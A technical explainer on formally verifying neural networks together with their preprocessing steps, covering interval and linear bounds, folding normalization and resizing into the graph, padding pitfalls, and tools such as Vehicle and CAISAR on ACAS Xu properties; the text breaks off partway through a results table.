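# Verifying neural networks together with their preprocessing, from raw inputs

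## What a verifier proves, and where preprocessing falls outside it

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in some set, not only on the inputs a tester tried. The set is usually infinite or too large to test exhaustively. It might contain all images that differ from a given photograph only slightly in the brightness of each pixel, or all positions of an approaching aircraft beyond a certain distance. Programs called verifiers search for these proofs automatically.

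A verifier's proof normally covers only the network. In most working systems, however, ordinary code processes the data before the network receives it. For example, a camera delivers pixel values from 0 to 255, and the code resizes the picture, divides by 255, subtracts an average, and divides by a standard deviation before running the network. A proof about the network's inputs is therefore about the numbers this code produces, and someone still has to connect it to the raw data.

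### The standard query

Mathematically, a network is a function f from one list of real numbers to another. It consists of weighted sums and of simple nonlinear functions such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its argument if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The standard verification query about f has the form:

for every x in X, f(x) satisfies Q.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) calls the condition on x the precondition and the condition on the output the postcondition. In a typical robustness query, X contains every image whose pixels are each within 0.1 of the corresponding pixel of a fixed image c, and Q requires the network to assign each image the same class as c. A counterexample is an x in X whose output violates Q.

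In practice a verifier reads two files. One contains the network as an ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) graph, whose nodes are operations on arrays of numbers. The other contains the property in a query language called VNN-LIB. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025), such a property usually says that if each input x_i lies between two constants a_i and b_i, the outputs must stay within their own limits or keep a certain order. So X is a box, with one independent range per input. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that the one-line definition of robustness turns into a couple of thousand lines for a small image, and that the user must negate it by hand. The negation is needed because the file describes a counterexample, and the verifier proves the property by showing that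 no x fits the description.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) keeps the network and the query in separate files so that a verifier can check the same model file that engineers deploy, rather than a copy inside the query. However, the deployed model file often leaves out the preprocessing.

### Bounds, and what a failed proof means

A verifier is sound if its proofs are never wrong. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property and refutes every false one. Most verifiers start from a method that is sound but not complete. They compute a set that contains all possible outputs, then check whether the whole set satisfies Q.

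*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) gives an example small enough to work by hand. A network receives the distance x to an intruding aircraft, between 4 and 6, and its angle of approach y, between 1 and 5. Two hidden neurons compute ReLU(2x + 3y) and ReLU(x + y). The output is the first value minus the second, a steering angle that must not exceed 20.

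Interval bounds give each quantity a lowest and a highest value. Here 2x + 3y lies in [11, 27] and x + y lies in [5, 11]. Both are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The output is their difference, so its bounds are [11 − 11, 27 − 5] = [0, 22]. These bounds are sound, but they don't prove that the output stays within the limit, because 22 exceeds it. The output can never reach 22, since 27 requires x = 6 and y = 5 while 5 requires x = 4 and y = 1. Interval bounds don't account for both neurons depending on the same x and y.

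Linear bounds keep that record. Instead of two numbers, the verifier carries the formulas forward and subtracts them: (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y. Over the given ranges this lies in [6, 16], which proves the property. The result is exact only because neither ReLU can receive a negative number. When the input z to a ReLU may have either sign, no single linear formula describes the output, so the verifier encloses it between straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, Albarghouthi shows that ReLU(z) is at least 0 and at least z, and at most (z + 1)/2. At z = 0 the true value is 0 but the upper line allows 1/2, and a deep network can contain thousands of such gaps.

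The other remedy is to split the input range. Cutting the range of y at 3 and applying plain interval bounds to each half gives [2, 16] for the lower half and [6, 20] for the upper. Together these prove, without any formulas, that the angle never exceeds 20. Wang and colleagues prove that repeated splitting brings the bounds as close to the true range as desired, provided the function is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its value changes at a limited rate. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving both inputs here gives four boxes, while halving every input of a 32 by 32 pixel color image gives 2 to the power 3,072. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that splitting becomes drastically less efficient as inputs are added.

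For image networks, verifiers therefore tend to split on neurons, treating the cases where a certain ReLU is active or inactive as separate problems. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes how this search, called branch and bound, restores the completeness that linear bounds lack. Exact encodings of the whole network as a logical or optimization problem are complete from the start but scale badly, as *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) notes.

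All these approaches are in use, as the list of tools in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, makes plain. A deliberately simple entrant, SuperSimple, searches for counterexamples, then tries linear bounds, and answers "unknown" if both fail. PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. SobolBox samples the inputs and reports a property as true when the sampled outputs give no sign of a violation; its developer calls such answers high-confidence but unsound. The competition's scoring reflects how much soundness matters: a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one costs 150. (Even a sound verifier usually reasons about exact real numbers, while deployed networks compute in floating point, a mismatch at the center of *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025).)

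Albarghouthi uses the term abstract transformer for a rule that maps a set of possible inputs of an operation to a set containing all its possible outputs, and shows that sound rules compose, so applying the rule for one function and then the rule for the next gives a result that is sound for both together. The functions need not be layers of a network, so a verifier can in principle include any preprocessing step that has a sound rule. How tight the rule is and whether existing tools support it are harder questions.

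### The raw query

Let r be a raw input, such as an array of pixel values from 0 to 255, and let p be the preprocessing map, the fixed function that turns r into the input of the network. The question that the owner of the system cares about is then:

for every r in R, f(p(r)) satisfies Q.

Alberti and colleagues observe that normalization commonly happens at runtime, outside the network, and that a VNN-LIB file does not describe it. Cordeiro and colleagues model the deployed solution as three functions applied in sequence: an embedding of meaningful objects into vectors, the network, and a translation of its output back into meaningful terms. Their examples of embeddings include normalization and image resizing. They call the distance between properties of the meaningful objects and constraints on the vectors the embedding gap. Some projects close this gap. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study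 in drug dosing, states its property on a patient's actual measurements and defines the normalization inside the specification.

A proof about f alone can still answer the raw query. Let p(R) be the set of all network inputs that preprocessing can produce from R. If X contains p(R) and every x in X satisfies the property, then so does p(r) for every r in R. This holds for any p.

The converse fails, because a property can hold for every raw input but not for every point in the box. Suppose that x and y in the steering network both come from one raw reading r between 0 and 1, through x = 4 + 2r and y = 5 − 4r. The output x + 2y is then 14 − 6r, which lies between 8 and 14, so every raw reading satisfies a limit of 15. The smallest box around the possible pairs (x, y) is the same as before, [4, 6] by [1, 5], and at its corner (6, 5) the output is 16, which exceeds the limit.

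A better verifier does not help, because a complete one will correctly report (6, 5) as a counterexample, even though no raw input produces that point (x = 6 requires r = 1, and y = 5 requires r = 0). Splitting the box does not help either, because one of the pieces always contains (6, 5). Splitting the raw range does help. For r up to one half, x and y are each at most 5, so the output is at most 15. For larger r, x is at most 6 and y is at most 3, so the output is at most 12. With p inside the verified function, linear bounds give 14 − 6r without any splitting.

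The extra points appear whenever several network inputs depend on the same raw quantity. Albarghouthi's example is the set of pairs (x, x) with x from 0 to 1. These pairs form a diagonal line, but the tightest box around it is the full square. If p instead rescales each raw value separately, it turns a box into a box, and the conversion adds no extra points.

Two benchmarks described by Ladner and colleagues use boxes that include points no real input produces. MetaRoom tests image classifiers for indoor robots against very small camera movements, such as a hundredth of a millimeter along one axis. The size of the movement alone determines the whole image, but the benchmark gives the verifier a separate range for each of 5,376 pixel values. The box therefore includes images in which neighboring pixels change in combinations that no camera movement produces. In safeNLP, a language model turns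 reworded versions of a sentence into vectors of 30 numbers, and the benchmark draws the smallest box around them. Most points in such a box presumably correspond to no sentence. For both benchmarks, a proof holds for every point in the box, but a counterexample may not correspond to any camera movement or sentence, so someone has to check whether it does.

### When the image stays fixed and an angle varies

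Researchers also put a function in front of the network for a different purpose, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose that a classifier recognizes a traffic sign, and the question is whether it still does so when the camera tilts by up to five degrees either way. Here the image x stays fixed. What varies is a transformation parameter, the angle, and the function g(x, angle) returns the rotated image. The query becomes:

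for every angle in A, f(g(x, angle)) satisfies Q.

The map p is code that runs in the deployed system, while g is usually a model of what might happen to the picture before the system receives it. If the verifier's version of p is wrong, the proof is about a different program from the one deployed. An error in g leaves the program the same, but the proof then covers image changes that differ from those a tilting camera produces.

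The mathematics also differs. Rotating an image by exactly five degrees makes each new pixel a weighted mean of old ones. The weights are constant, so a verifier can handle the rotation like a network layer. Rotation by an unknown angle is much harder, because both the weights and the choice of pixels to average change with the angle, and the weights involve sines and cosines. But an angle has only one dimension, compared with thousands for an image, so input splitting becomes practical again. A hundred slices of a tenth of a degree cover the whole ten-degree range.

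A real system can face both at once, which gives the combined form:

for every r in R and every angle in A, f(p(g(r, angle))) satisfies Q.

This is the rotation problem for a system with preprocessing if R contains only one image, and the raw query if A contains only the angle zero. The order of p and g matters because rotation leaves empty corners, which software often fills with zeros. A zero is black in the raw picture, but after normalization by subtracting an average, it is the average brightness. A proof about rotating the normalized image would therefore cover pictures with gray corners, while the system receives pictures with black ones.

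### Three ways to include the missing steps

One response is to convert the property by computing p(R), or a box that contains it, and passing that set to an unmodified verifier together with the unmodified network. This has the drawback shown in the steering example, unless the preprocessing treats each value separately.

Another approach, called folding, is to extend the graph so that the verified network begins with the preprocessing and takes raw values as its input. Alberti and colleagues automate this by translating arithmetic in a property into ONNX operations and attaching them to the network. The distribution-shift benchmark in the VNN-COMP report extends the idea by placing a trained image generator in front of a digit classifier. The verifier varies the few numbers that control the generator to produce sheared digits. The proof covers only images that this generator can produce,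 which may not include every real shear. Roy and colleagues object to merging model files in general because the file that the verifier checks is no longer the file that runs. This objection applies to a folded graph unless engineers deploy the folded version.

The remaining response, developed mainly for rotations and similar changes, is to bound the whole transformation as one function. A rotation combines trigonometric functions, products and averages, and bounding each step separately with intervals widens the result at every step, in the same way that [6, 16] became [0, 22]. This method instead finds two linear functions of the angle for each pixel, one below and one above the result of the entire rotation, and starts the network's own bounds from those. Because all the pixel bounds depend on the same angle, they already exclude many of the impossible images that a box would pass to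 the network.

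## Normalization, fixed resizing and clipping as exact layers

Affine preprocessing steps fit into the verified graph without approximation. In an affine step, each output value is a weighted sum of input values plus a constant, as in a network's own linear layers, and the weights and constant are the same for every image. Normalization, cropping and resizing between fixed sizes are all affine. Clipping is not affine, but two ReLUs reproduce it exactly.

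### Folding normalization into the first layer

Let r_c be the raw value of a pixel in color channel c, on a scale from 0 to 1. Normalization subtracts a fixed mean μ_c and divides by a fixed standard deviation σ_c:

x_c = (r_c − μ_c) / σ_c.

(Some systems use the mean and deviation of the image itself, and then the step is no longer affine.) If the network's first layer computes Wx + b, substituting for x gives

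W(r − μ)/σ + b = (W/σ) r + (b − Wμ/σ),

where each weight is divided by the σ of its own channel. A layer with weights W/σ and bias b − Wμ/σ therefore gives the same result on raw values as the original layer gives on normalized ones.

DagsHub's *imagenet_dataset_params.yaml*, a settings file for the ImageNet photo collection, lists the usual normalization constants for red, green and blue, with means of 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 and standard deviations of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. For example, a neuron might take one normalized pixel as input, with weights 0.229, −0.448 and 0.225 and no bias. Folding the normalization into this neuron gives weights of 1, −2 and 1 and a bias of −(0.485 − 0.912 + 0.406) = 0.021. For a mid-gray pixel, with 0.5 in every channel, the folded neuron computes 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 + 0.021 = 0.021. The original neuron receives the normalized values 0.0655, 0.1964 and 0.4178,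 and its weighted sum is also 0.021.

If pixels arrive as numbers from 0 to 255, both constants are 255 times larger, so red has a mean of 123.675 and a standard deviation of 58.395. These larger values appear in *How to include Normalize (mean/std) preprocessing during ONNX to HEF conversion?*, a thread on the chip maker Hailo's forum in which a user asks whether to build normalization into the model before exporting it or leave it to the chip's compiler. The reply gives a one-line compiler setting. Either choice works, but doing both normalizes the input twice, and a proof about the exported file then describes a different function from the one on the chip.

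### What a budget of 8/255 means in each channel

Robustness queries often allow every raw pixel value to change by up to 8/255, which is 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Normalization divides the change by σ, so the same budget has a different size in each channel of the network's input:

| Channel | Raw change of 8/255, after normalization | Normalized change of 8/255, in raw units |
|---|---|---|
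| Red | 0.137 | 1.83/255 |
| Green | 0.140 | 1.79/255 |
| Blue | 0.139 | 1.80/255 |

The right-hand column shows the effect of an easy mistake, applying the 8/255 bound after normalization instead of before. The resulting proof is valid but covers a much smaller set of images than intended. For red values, the bound becomes 1.83 raw pixel steps. Raw pixels take whole values, so a red value can move by only one step up or down, which leaves three possible values instead of the intended seventeen.

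Using the red figure for all three channels is a smaller error of the same kind. A normalized change of 0.137 is about 7.8 steps of green, so the proof doesn't cover a green change of exactly 8 steps. The green figure, 0.1401 when rounded up, covers 8 steps in every channel, though in red it extends to about 8.2. The box should also stop at black and white, which normalize to −2.118 and 2.249 in red, because a pixel at 250 can rise by only 5 steps.

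If the user enters the correct limits for each channel, folding normalization into the network changes neither the guarantee nor its tightness, because normalization maps a box to a box.

### Zeros at the border

A convolution computes each output from a small window of pixels, using the same grid of weights, the kernel, at every position. *Diverse Branch Block* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows how to merge a single-pixel convolution with a following one that has a larger kernel. Normalization is a single-pixel convolution with weight 1/σ_c and bias −μ_c/σ_c, so it can be merged into the next convolution in the same way. The constant −μ_c/σ_c contributes the same amount in every window, so the new bias includes this constant times the sum of the kernel's weights for that channel.

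That argument fails if the convolution pads its input with zeros, as many do so that the kernel can also be applied at the edges. The deployed system pads the normalized image, where zero is the mean color. After naive folding, the same layer pads the raw image, where zero is black, which normalizes to −2.118 in the red channel. The empty corners of a rotated picture cause the same problem.

Suppose the kernel is 3 by 3 with every weight equal to 1/9, and the red channel equals its mean everywhere. The deployed layer outputs 0 at every position. In the folded layer, the nine pixels of an interior window contribute μ/σ in total, which the bias of −μ/σ cancels. At an edge, three of the nine positions lie in the rim and contribute nothing, so the output is −(3/9)(2.118), or about −0.71. In a corner, five positions lie in the rim and the output is −1.18. The edge error equals the effect of darkening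 the whole window by 41 brightness steps, while the query covers changes of 8 steps.

A proof about this graph is about the wrong function. The error depends only on μ, σ and the kernel weights that fall in the rim, so it is the same for every image. Comparing the first layer's outputs before and after folding on a single photograph is therefore enough to detect it. Comparing predicted classes may miss it, because with a 3 by 3 kernel less than 2 percent of the positions in a 224 by 224 image touch the rim.

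Ding and colleagues solve the same problem by changing the network so that the border around the intermediate image holds the constant −μ/σ (in their notation, the first layer's bias) instead of zero. They can do this because they design the layers before training. A verifier has to reproduce a network already trained with zeros in the border, so its correction must preserve those zeros. One way is to pad the raw image with μ, which normalizes to zero, and then apply the folded convolution without padding. But the means differ by channel, and ONNX's Pad operator takes one fill value for the whole array, so the graph needs a separate Pad for each channel. Some tools also limit padding. *DNNV* (2021), a program that translates networks for thirteen verifiers, folds Pad operations into the next layer because many verifiers of that time could not process them. According to its current documentation,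 MathWorks' *verifyNetworkRobustness*, a MATLAB function, still restricts some layers to a padding value of 0.

The simpler fix is to keep normalization as a separate layer before the convolution. DNNV in effect does this, since it merges two convolutions only if neither pads with zeros. The extra layer adds a little computation but loses no precision. A compromise is to keep only the subtraction separate and fold the division into the kernel. The padded zeros are still zero after division by σ, so the output stays correct at the edges.

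### Cropping, grayscale, filters and resizing

Many other steps multiply the list of raw values by a constant matrix. For a crop at a fixed place or a reordering of the color channels, each row of the matrix has a single 1, which picks out one raw value. For grayscale conversion, each row has three nonzero weights, commonly 0.299 for red, 0.587 for green and 0.114 for blue. A fixed blur is a convolution with constant weights. Ding and colleagues show that average pooling, which replaces each K by K window with its mean, is also a convolution, with every kernel weight equal to 1/K².

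Resizing looks more complicated because new pixels fall between old ones. The usual method is bilinear interpolation, a weighted mean of the four nearest pixels. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, write the value at position (i, j) as the sum, over all pixels p(k, l) of the original image, of

p(k, l) · max(0, 1 − |i − k|) · max(0, 1 − |j − l|).

They need the formula for rotations, where i and j depend on an unknown angle. When both image sizes are fixed, i and j are constants, and so are the two factors that multiply each pixel.

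Consider a row of three pixels a, b and c that shrinks to two. Under a common convention (libraries differ on where the new pixels lie), the new positions are a quarter of the way from a to b and three quarters of the way from b to c:

y₁ = 0.75a + 0.25b
y₂ = 0.25b + 0.75c.

These weights form a 2 by 3 matrix R. Applying the same rule along the rows and columns of a 3 by 3 image P gives the 2 by 2 image R P Rᵀ, where Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns exchanged. This form is more practical than a single matrix, which for a resize from 640 by 640 to 256 by 256 has about 27 billion entries per color channel, nearly all zero, while the corresponding R has 163,840. Halving an image's width and height is simpler still, because under this convention it is the same as averaging each 2 by 2 block of pixels. Most software also rounds the resized values to whole numbers, which a matrix cannot do.

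If every raw pixel can vary by up to ε, then y₁ and y₂ can each vary by up to ε, so the smallest box around the resized row allows ±ε for both. If the network computes y₁ − y₂, a simple edge detector, the box allows this difference to change by up to ±2ε. When the graph includes the resizing matrix, b cancels and the difference is 0.75(a − c), which can change by only ±1.5ε. As in the steering example, the extra range comes from corners of the box that no raw input reaches.

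The loss compounds in two dimensions. A neuron that adds two diagonally opposite pixels of the 2 by 2 result and subtracts the other two can actually change by only ±2.25ε, but the box allows ±4ε. The loss is worse when an image is enlarged. If two pixels a and b become the three pixels a, (a + b)/2 and b, the first minus twice the second plus the third is always zero, but the box still allows it to change by ±4ε.

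No such loss occurs if each raw value feeds at most one output, as in a crop, a conversion to a single gray channel, or an average over blocks that don't overlap. But a network built for color photographs often receives three identical copies of the gray channel, and a box also includes inputs in which the copies differ.

With the resize matrix in the graph, linear bounds give ±1.5ε, but interval bounds computed layer by layer return to ±2ε. Multiplying the matrix into the next layer first also gives an interval verifier ±1.5ε, although for a large image this can turn a small kernel into a very large matrix.

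### Clipping

Some fixed filters produce values outside the valid range. A common sharpening filter takes five times a pixel and subtracts its four neighbors, so raw values between 0 and 1 can give anything from −4 to 5. Software then clips the result: negative values become 0 and values above 1 become 1. Two ReLUs express this exactly:

clip(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

Below 0 both terms vanish, between 0 and 1 only the first is active and gives z, and above 1 the difference is z − (z − 1) = 1. (After bilinear resizing the clip does nothing, because a weighted mean of values between 0 and 1 stays in that range, so an engineer can leave it out of the graph.)

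An exact formula does not guarantee exact bounds. Let z range from −1 to 2. Interval bounds put ReLU(z) in [0, 2] and ReLU(z − 1) in [0, 1], so their difference lies in [−1, 2], the same range as the unclipped z. Linear bounds are tighter, but the upper line for the first ReLU is (2/3)(z + 1), which is 4/3 at z = 1, where the second ReLU may be 0. Bounding the two ReLUs separately therefore allows a clipped pixel to be as large as 4/3.

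Writing the same function as 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(z)) avoids this. Here the inner ReLU lies in [0, 2], one minus it lies in [−1, 1], and the outer ReLU lies in [0, 1], so even interval bounds keep the result in [0, 1].

For many pixels, z cannot cross 0 or 1, so both ReLUs behave as fixed linear functions. In an evenly gray region with raw value 0.5, for example, sharpening multiplies a raw budget of 8/255 by nine, to about 0.28, so z stays between 0.22 and 0.78. Clipping loosens the bounds or gives a branch-and-bound search more cases to split only at pixels where z can cross 0 or 1.

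### What current tools accept

A normalization setting inside the tool requires the least work from the user. In MathWorks' function, the network's input layer can subtract a mean, subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation, or rescale to a fixed range. The verifier has included these options since the 2023a release, but it rejects custom normalization functions. The setting also affects whether the perturbation budget applies to raw or normalized inputs. The documentation's examples let each pixel vary by 0.01, which is a raw amount if the input layer normalizes and a normalized amount if other code has already normalized the data.

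Verifiers that read a network as a list of layers can also handle preprocessing written as layers they support. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) lists convolution, average pooling, fully connected layers and batch normalization among the layers its MATLAB tool supports. In a trained network, batch normalization applies a fixed scale and shift to each channel, so a batch normalization layer at the front can normalize the input. The supported activation functions include Satlin, which is exactly clipping to [0, 1]. In the proof assistant Lean, TorchLean's *CROWN Operator Index* covers arithmetic, batch normalization, pooling, and shape and indexing operations, which are enough to express normalization, block averages and crops.

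auto_LiRPA, a library that computes linear bounds for networks written in PyTorch, is more flexible. It derives bounds for general computational graphs, so a user can write the preprocessing as ordinary lines of code before the network. For an operation outside its repertoire, auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators* describes how to supply the computation together with a class that bounds it. Cohen and colleagues package their image transformations this way. The soundness of the result then rests partly on the bounding rule that the user wrote.

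Since the 2026a release, MATLAB can also pass ONNX and PyTorch models to α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines linear bounds with branch and bound. For this verifier, MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions* offers an efficient default mode for convolutions, which may not support every architecture, and a slower mode that supports more. An unusual convolution at the front of the graph, such as a resize, might require the slower mode.

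Whether a verifier can handle a preprocessing step can depend more on how the graph expresses the step than on what it computes. Alberti and colleagues tested their automatic folding on ten properties of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks take five inputs. The verifier PyRAT settled six of the properties in their normalized form, but only two after the platform had attached the normalization to the graph; the rest timed out. The verifier nnenum gave unchanged answers on seven and crashed on three because of a bug in its ONNX reader. Marabou failed on all ten because it doesn't support Concat, the operator that joins arrays. Its Python version accepts more operators, but it reported counterexamples to several properties that hold.

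Alberti and colleagues attribute the slowdown to their translation, which extracts each input, does arithmetic on it separately and joins the results, while verifiers work best on large arrays. The mathematics does not explain these failures, since normalizing five numbers can be folded into the first layer without adding a node. Folding by hand avoids the extra operators, including Concat.

Some tools simplify the graph themselves. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes fusing a matrix multiplication with the addition that follows it, and DNNV also merges consecutive matrix multiplications. In DNNV's own study, rewriting networks and translating file formats raised the number of verifier-benchmark pairs that worked from 68 to 166, out of 223 that seemed possible. A crop or a channel swap is therefore more likely to run on an arbitrary verifier if it is written as a matrix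 multiplication or a convolution than as a series of indexing operations.

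## Stating properties in raw units

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, locate the embedding gap, between properties in meaningful units and the constraints that a verifier checks, within a proof about a complete system. Let s be the ordinary program around the network, p the preprocessing map, f the network, and u a function that turns the network's output back into a meaningful result. The engineer chooses a property Φ of the combined function u(f(p(r))), stated in meaningful units, and a property Ξ of the network alone, stated on its own numbers. The proof then has three parts:

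- If a function satisfies Φ, the program s is safe when it uses that function.
- If a network satisfies Ξ, then putting p before it and u after it gives a function that satisfies Φ.
- The trained network f satisfies Ξ.

Proof assistants, which are programs for constructing and checking proofs, handle ordinary code well, so they are well suited to proving that Φ makes the program safe. They handle networks poorly, and the largest network verified entirely inside one had a few hundred neurons. Verifiers can prove Ξ for much larger networks, but they are not designed to analyze arbitrary preprocessing code. Neither kind of tool is therefore well suited to proving that Ξ implies Φ. Daggitt and colleagues use "embedding gap" to mean the lack of a practical way to prove this step.

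### A property of ACAS Xu in two sets of units

The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu is a simple example of this gap. Ladner and colleagues describe the benchmark as 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. The five inputs are the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for the possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Four of the ten standard properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, for a total of 186 queries.

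Alberti and colleagues give the first property, φ1, in its original units. If the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away, the system's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, and the intruder flies at 60 or less, then the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500. The two angles may take any valid value. (The property limits one score. It doesn't establish that "clear of conflict" wins.)

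Each input has its own mean and range, and normalization subtracts the one and divides by the other. The distance condition becomes

x ≥ (55,947.691 − mean) / range,

with the constants for distance, and the speed conditions change in the same way. Since every range is positive, no inequality changes direction. For the score the calculation runs backwards, because the network produces a normalized score o and the raw score is 373.94992 · o + 7.51888. The raw score is at most 1,500 exactly when

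o ≤ (1,500 − 7.51888) / 373.94992 ≈ 3.991.

The query file describes a counterexample, so it asks for a score above 3.991.

As with pixels, this conversion loses nothing, but users can make mistakes in it. Rounding the threshold up to 3.992 allows raw scores of up to 1,500.33, while rounding it down to 3.991 makes the property slightly stronger than φ1. Input limits need to be rounded outwards, since rounding them inwards leaves out some raw inputs. A user who forgets the conversion and enters 1,500 allows raw scores of up to about 561,000, and a verifier may well prove that useless property without any warning.

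Some of the other properties compare scores with each other. Alberti and colleagues' specification uses the same mean and range for every score, so normalization doesn't change these comparisons, and only the input limits need converting.

Converting the values by hand works with every verifier and doesn't change the model file. But it produces a property file of unitless numbers that an aviation expert can't check. Alberti and colleagues point out that the ACAS Xu properties distributed with the verifier Marabou contain normalized values, although the paper that introduced the properties gives raw values.

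### Vehicle: solving for the raw values

Daggitt and colleagues' tool, Vehicle, automates the conversion. The user writes the preprocessing map as a function, states the property in raw units, and supplies the network file. The compiler then produces queries that involve only the network's inputs and outputs.

Their example is a network that keeps a car on a straight road in a changing crosswind. It receives the current and previous readings of a position sensor, r₀ and r₁, in meters from the center of the road, and returns a change in sideways velocity, v. The argument that the car stays on the road requires v + 2r₀ − r₁ to lie strictly between −1.25 and 1.25 whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25. The preprocessing map turns each reading r into x = (r + 4)/8.

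1. The compiler negates the property. A counterexample has both readings in range and a value of v + 2r₀ − r₁ that is either at least 1.25 or at most −1.25. The "or" leads to two queries.
2. It replaces the call to the network with variables x₀ and x₁ for the inputs and v for the output, and records that x₀ = (r₀ + 4)/8 and x₁ = (r₁ + 4)/8.
3. It solves these equations for the raw values: r₀ = 8x₀ − 4 and r₁ = 8x₁ − 4.
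4. It substitutes the solutions everywhere. The limits on the readings become 0.09375 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.90625, and the same for x₁. One query adds v + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≥ 5.25, and the other adds v + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≤ 2.75.

If Marabou finds that neither query has a solution, the property holds. If it finds a solution to either, Vehicle converts the counterexample back into meters. The added constraints combine inputs and outputs, so unlike φ1, they could not be written as separate limits on each quantity.

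*Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) gives the general algorithm. It handles several networks, repeated use of one network, and a network that receives another's output. For each call, the algorithm creates fresh input and output variables, then looks for equations that determine the raw values. It tries to solve for a whole array at once and works element by element only if that fails. It then merges calls whose inputs are provably equal, so that the verifier doesn't analyze the same network twice. Compiling all ten ACAS Xu properties took 0.47 seconds and produced 42 queries. For robustness properties, compilation time grew in proportion to the number of inputs, up to the 6,000 tested, whereas a version that always worked element by element quickly became impractical.

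Solving for the raw values also preserves relations between network inputs. In the earlier steering example, a single raw reading r between 0 and 1 gave x = 4 + 2r and y = 5 − 4r, and the smallest box contained the impossible point (6, 5). Substituting r = (x − 4)/2 into the second equation gives y = 13 − 2x, with x between 4 and 6. The point (6, 5) violates this equation, so it can't appear as a counterexample. But the verifier has to accept equations between inputs, and a verifier that computes its bounds from a box alone gains little from them.

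The method has trouble when preprocessing discards information. Take the resize of three pixels to two, y₁ = 0.75a + 0.25b and y₂ = 0.25b + 0.75c. Two equations can't determine three raw pixels, and the algorithm in the compilation paper stops with an error when it can't solve for a raw value. The *Vehicle* paper also mentions Fourier–Motzkin elimination, a classical method that removes a variable by requiring each of its lower limits to be no greater than each of its upper limits. If all three pixels lie between 0 and 1, solving for a and c leaves these limits on b:

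- lower limits: 0, 4y₁ − 3 and 4y₂ − 3;
- upper limits: 1, 4y₁ and 4y₂.

Comparing 4y₁ − 3 with 4y₂ gives y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0.75, and comparing 4y₂ − 3 with 4y₁ gives y₂ − y₁ ≤ 0.75. Together with the limits of 0 and 1 on y₁ and y₂, these inequalities describe exactly the pairs that resizing can produce. But three lower and three upper limits require nine comparisons, and removing more variables can multiply that number again. This is unlikely to be practical for a photograph, which has thousands of pixels to remove.

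The verifiers impose two further restrictions. Vehicle's Marabou queries must be linear, so the compiler rejects a preprocessing map that squares a raw value. The compilation algorithm could invert some nonlinear maps with a stronger equation solver, but the resulting query would need a verifier that accepts nonlinear constraints. The compiler also rejects properties that alternate between "for every" and "there exists", such as "for every patient there is a safe dose", because a verifier can only check whether some input satisfies a query.

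### CAISAR: moving the arithmetic into the graph

CAISAR, a platform by Alberti and colleagues, computes forwards from the raw values instead of solving backwards for them. Its specifications are written in WhyML, the language of an established platform for verifying ordinary programs. For φ1, the user defines one function that normalizes each input according to its position and another that converts a score back to raw units. The user then writes a short program that normalizes the raw input, applies the network, selects the "clear of conflict" score and converts it. The program's preconditions and postconditions contain the original numbers, including 1,500.

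CAISAR first loads the network and evaluates whatever it can compute in advance. The input is known to have five elements, so CAISAR can expand an operation on the whole vector into operations on single numbers. It then finds any arithmetic in the formula that the query format doesn't support and translates each piece into graph nodes. A Gather node extracts one raw value, Sub and Div nodes normalize it, and a Concat node joins the five results into the network's input array. After the network, Mul and Add nodes convert the score.

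CAISAR saves the result as a new ONNX file. The remaining formula sets simple limits, in raw units, on the new graph's inputs and output, and almost any verifier can read these. This is the folding described earlier, with the extra layers coming from the specification.

CAISAR never inverts the preprocessing, so it works even when the raw values can't be recovered. The three-pixel resize becomes a few multiplications and additions. The same technique can combine networks. In one of Alberti and colleagues' examples, a single graph applies a network to two different inputs, feeds one of the results into a second network, and adds the outputs. Conditionals would be possible in principle, since ONNX has an If operator, but few verifiers support it, so CAISAR uses only simple arithmetic. It also requires the length of every vector to be known in advance and can't directly handle alternating quantifiers.

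In their compilation paper, Daggitt and colleagues argue that tools such as CAISAR can't in general include normalization and allow only one application of one network. Alberti and colleagues' examples contradict both claims. CAISAR does have a practical limit, because it treats every input element separately. This is harmless for five aircraft measurements but would add hundreds of thousands of nodes for a 224 by 224 color image.

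### Ten properties through four solver interfaces

The test that Alberti and colleagues ran on ten ACAS Xu properties, each with one network, shows the cost of the added arithmetic case by case. The table gives the normalized result first and the raw result after the arrow, with average times over three runs. (maraboupy is Marabou's Python interface.)

| Property | PyRAT | nnenum | maraboupy |
|---|---|---|---|
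| φ1 | holds, 8 s → holds, 11 s | holds, 4 s → holds, 4 s | holds, 5 s → timeout |
| φ2 | holds, 19 s → holds, 38 s | holds, 4 s → crash | holds, 26 s → timeout |
| φ3 | timeout → timeout | holds, 4 s → holds, 4 s | timeout → timeout |
| φ4 | holds, 25 s → timeout | holds, 4 s → holds, 4 s | holds, 36 s → false counterexample |
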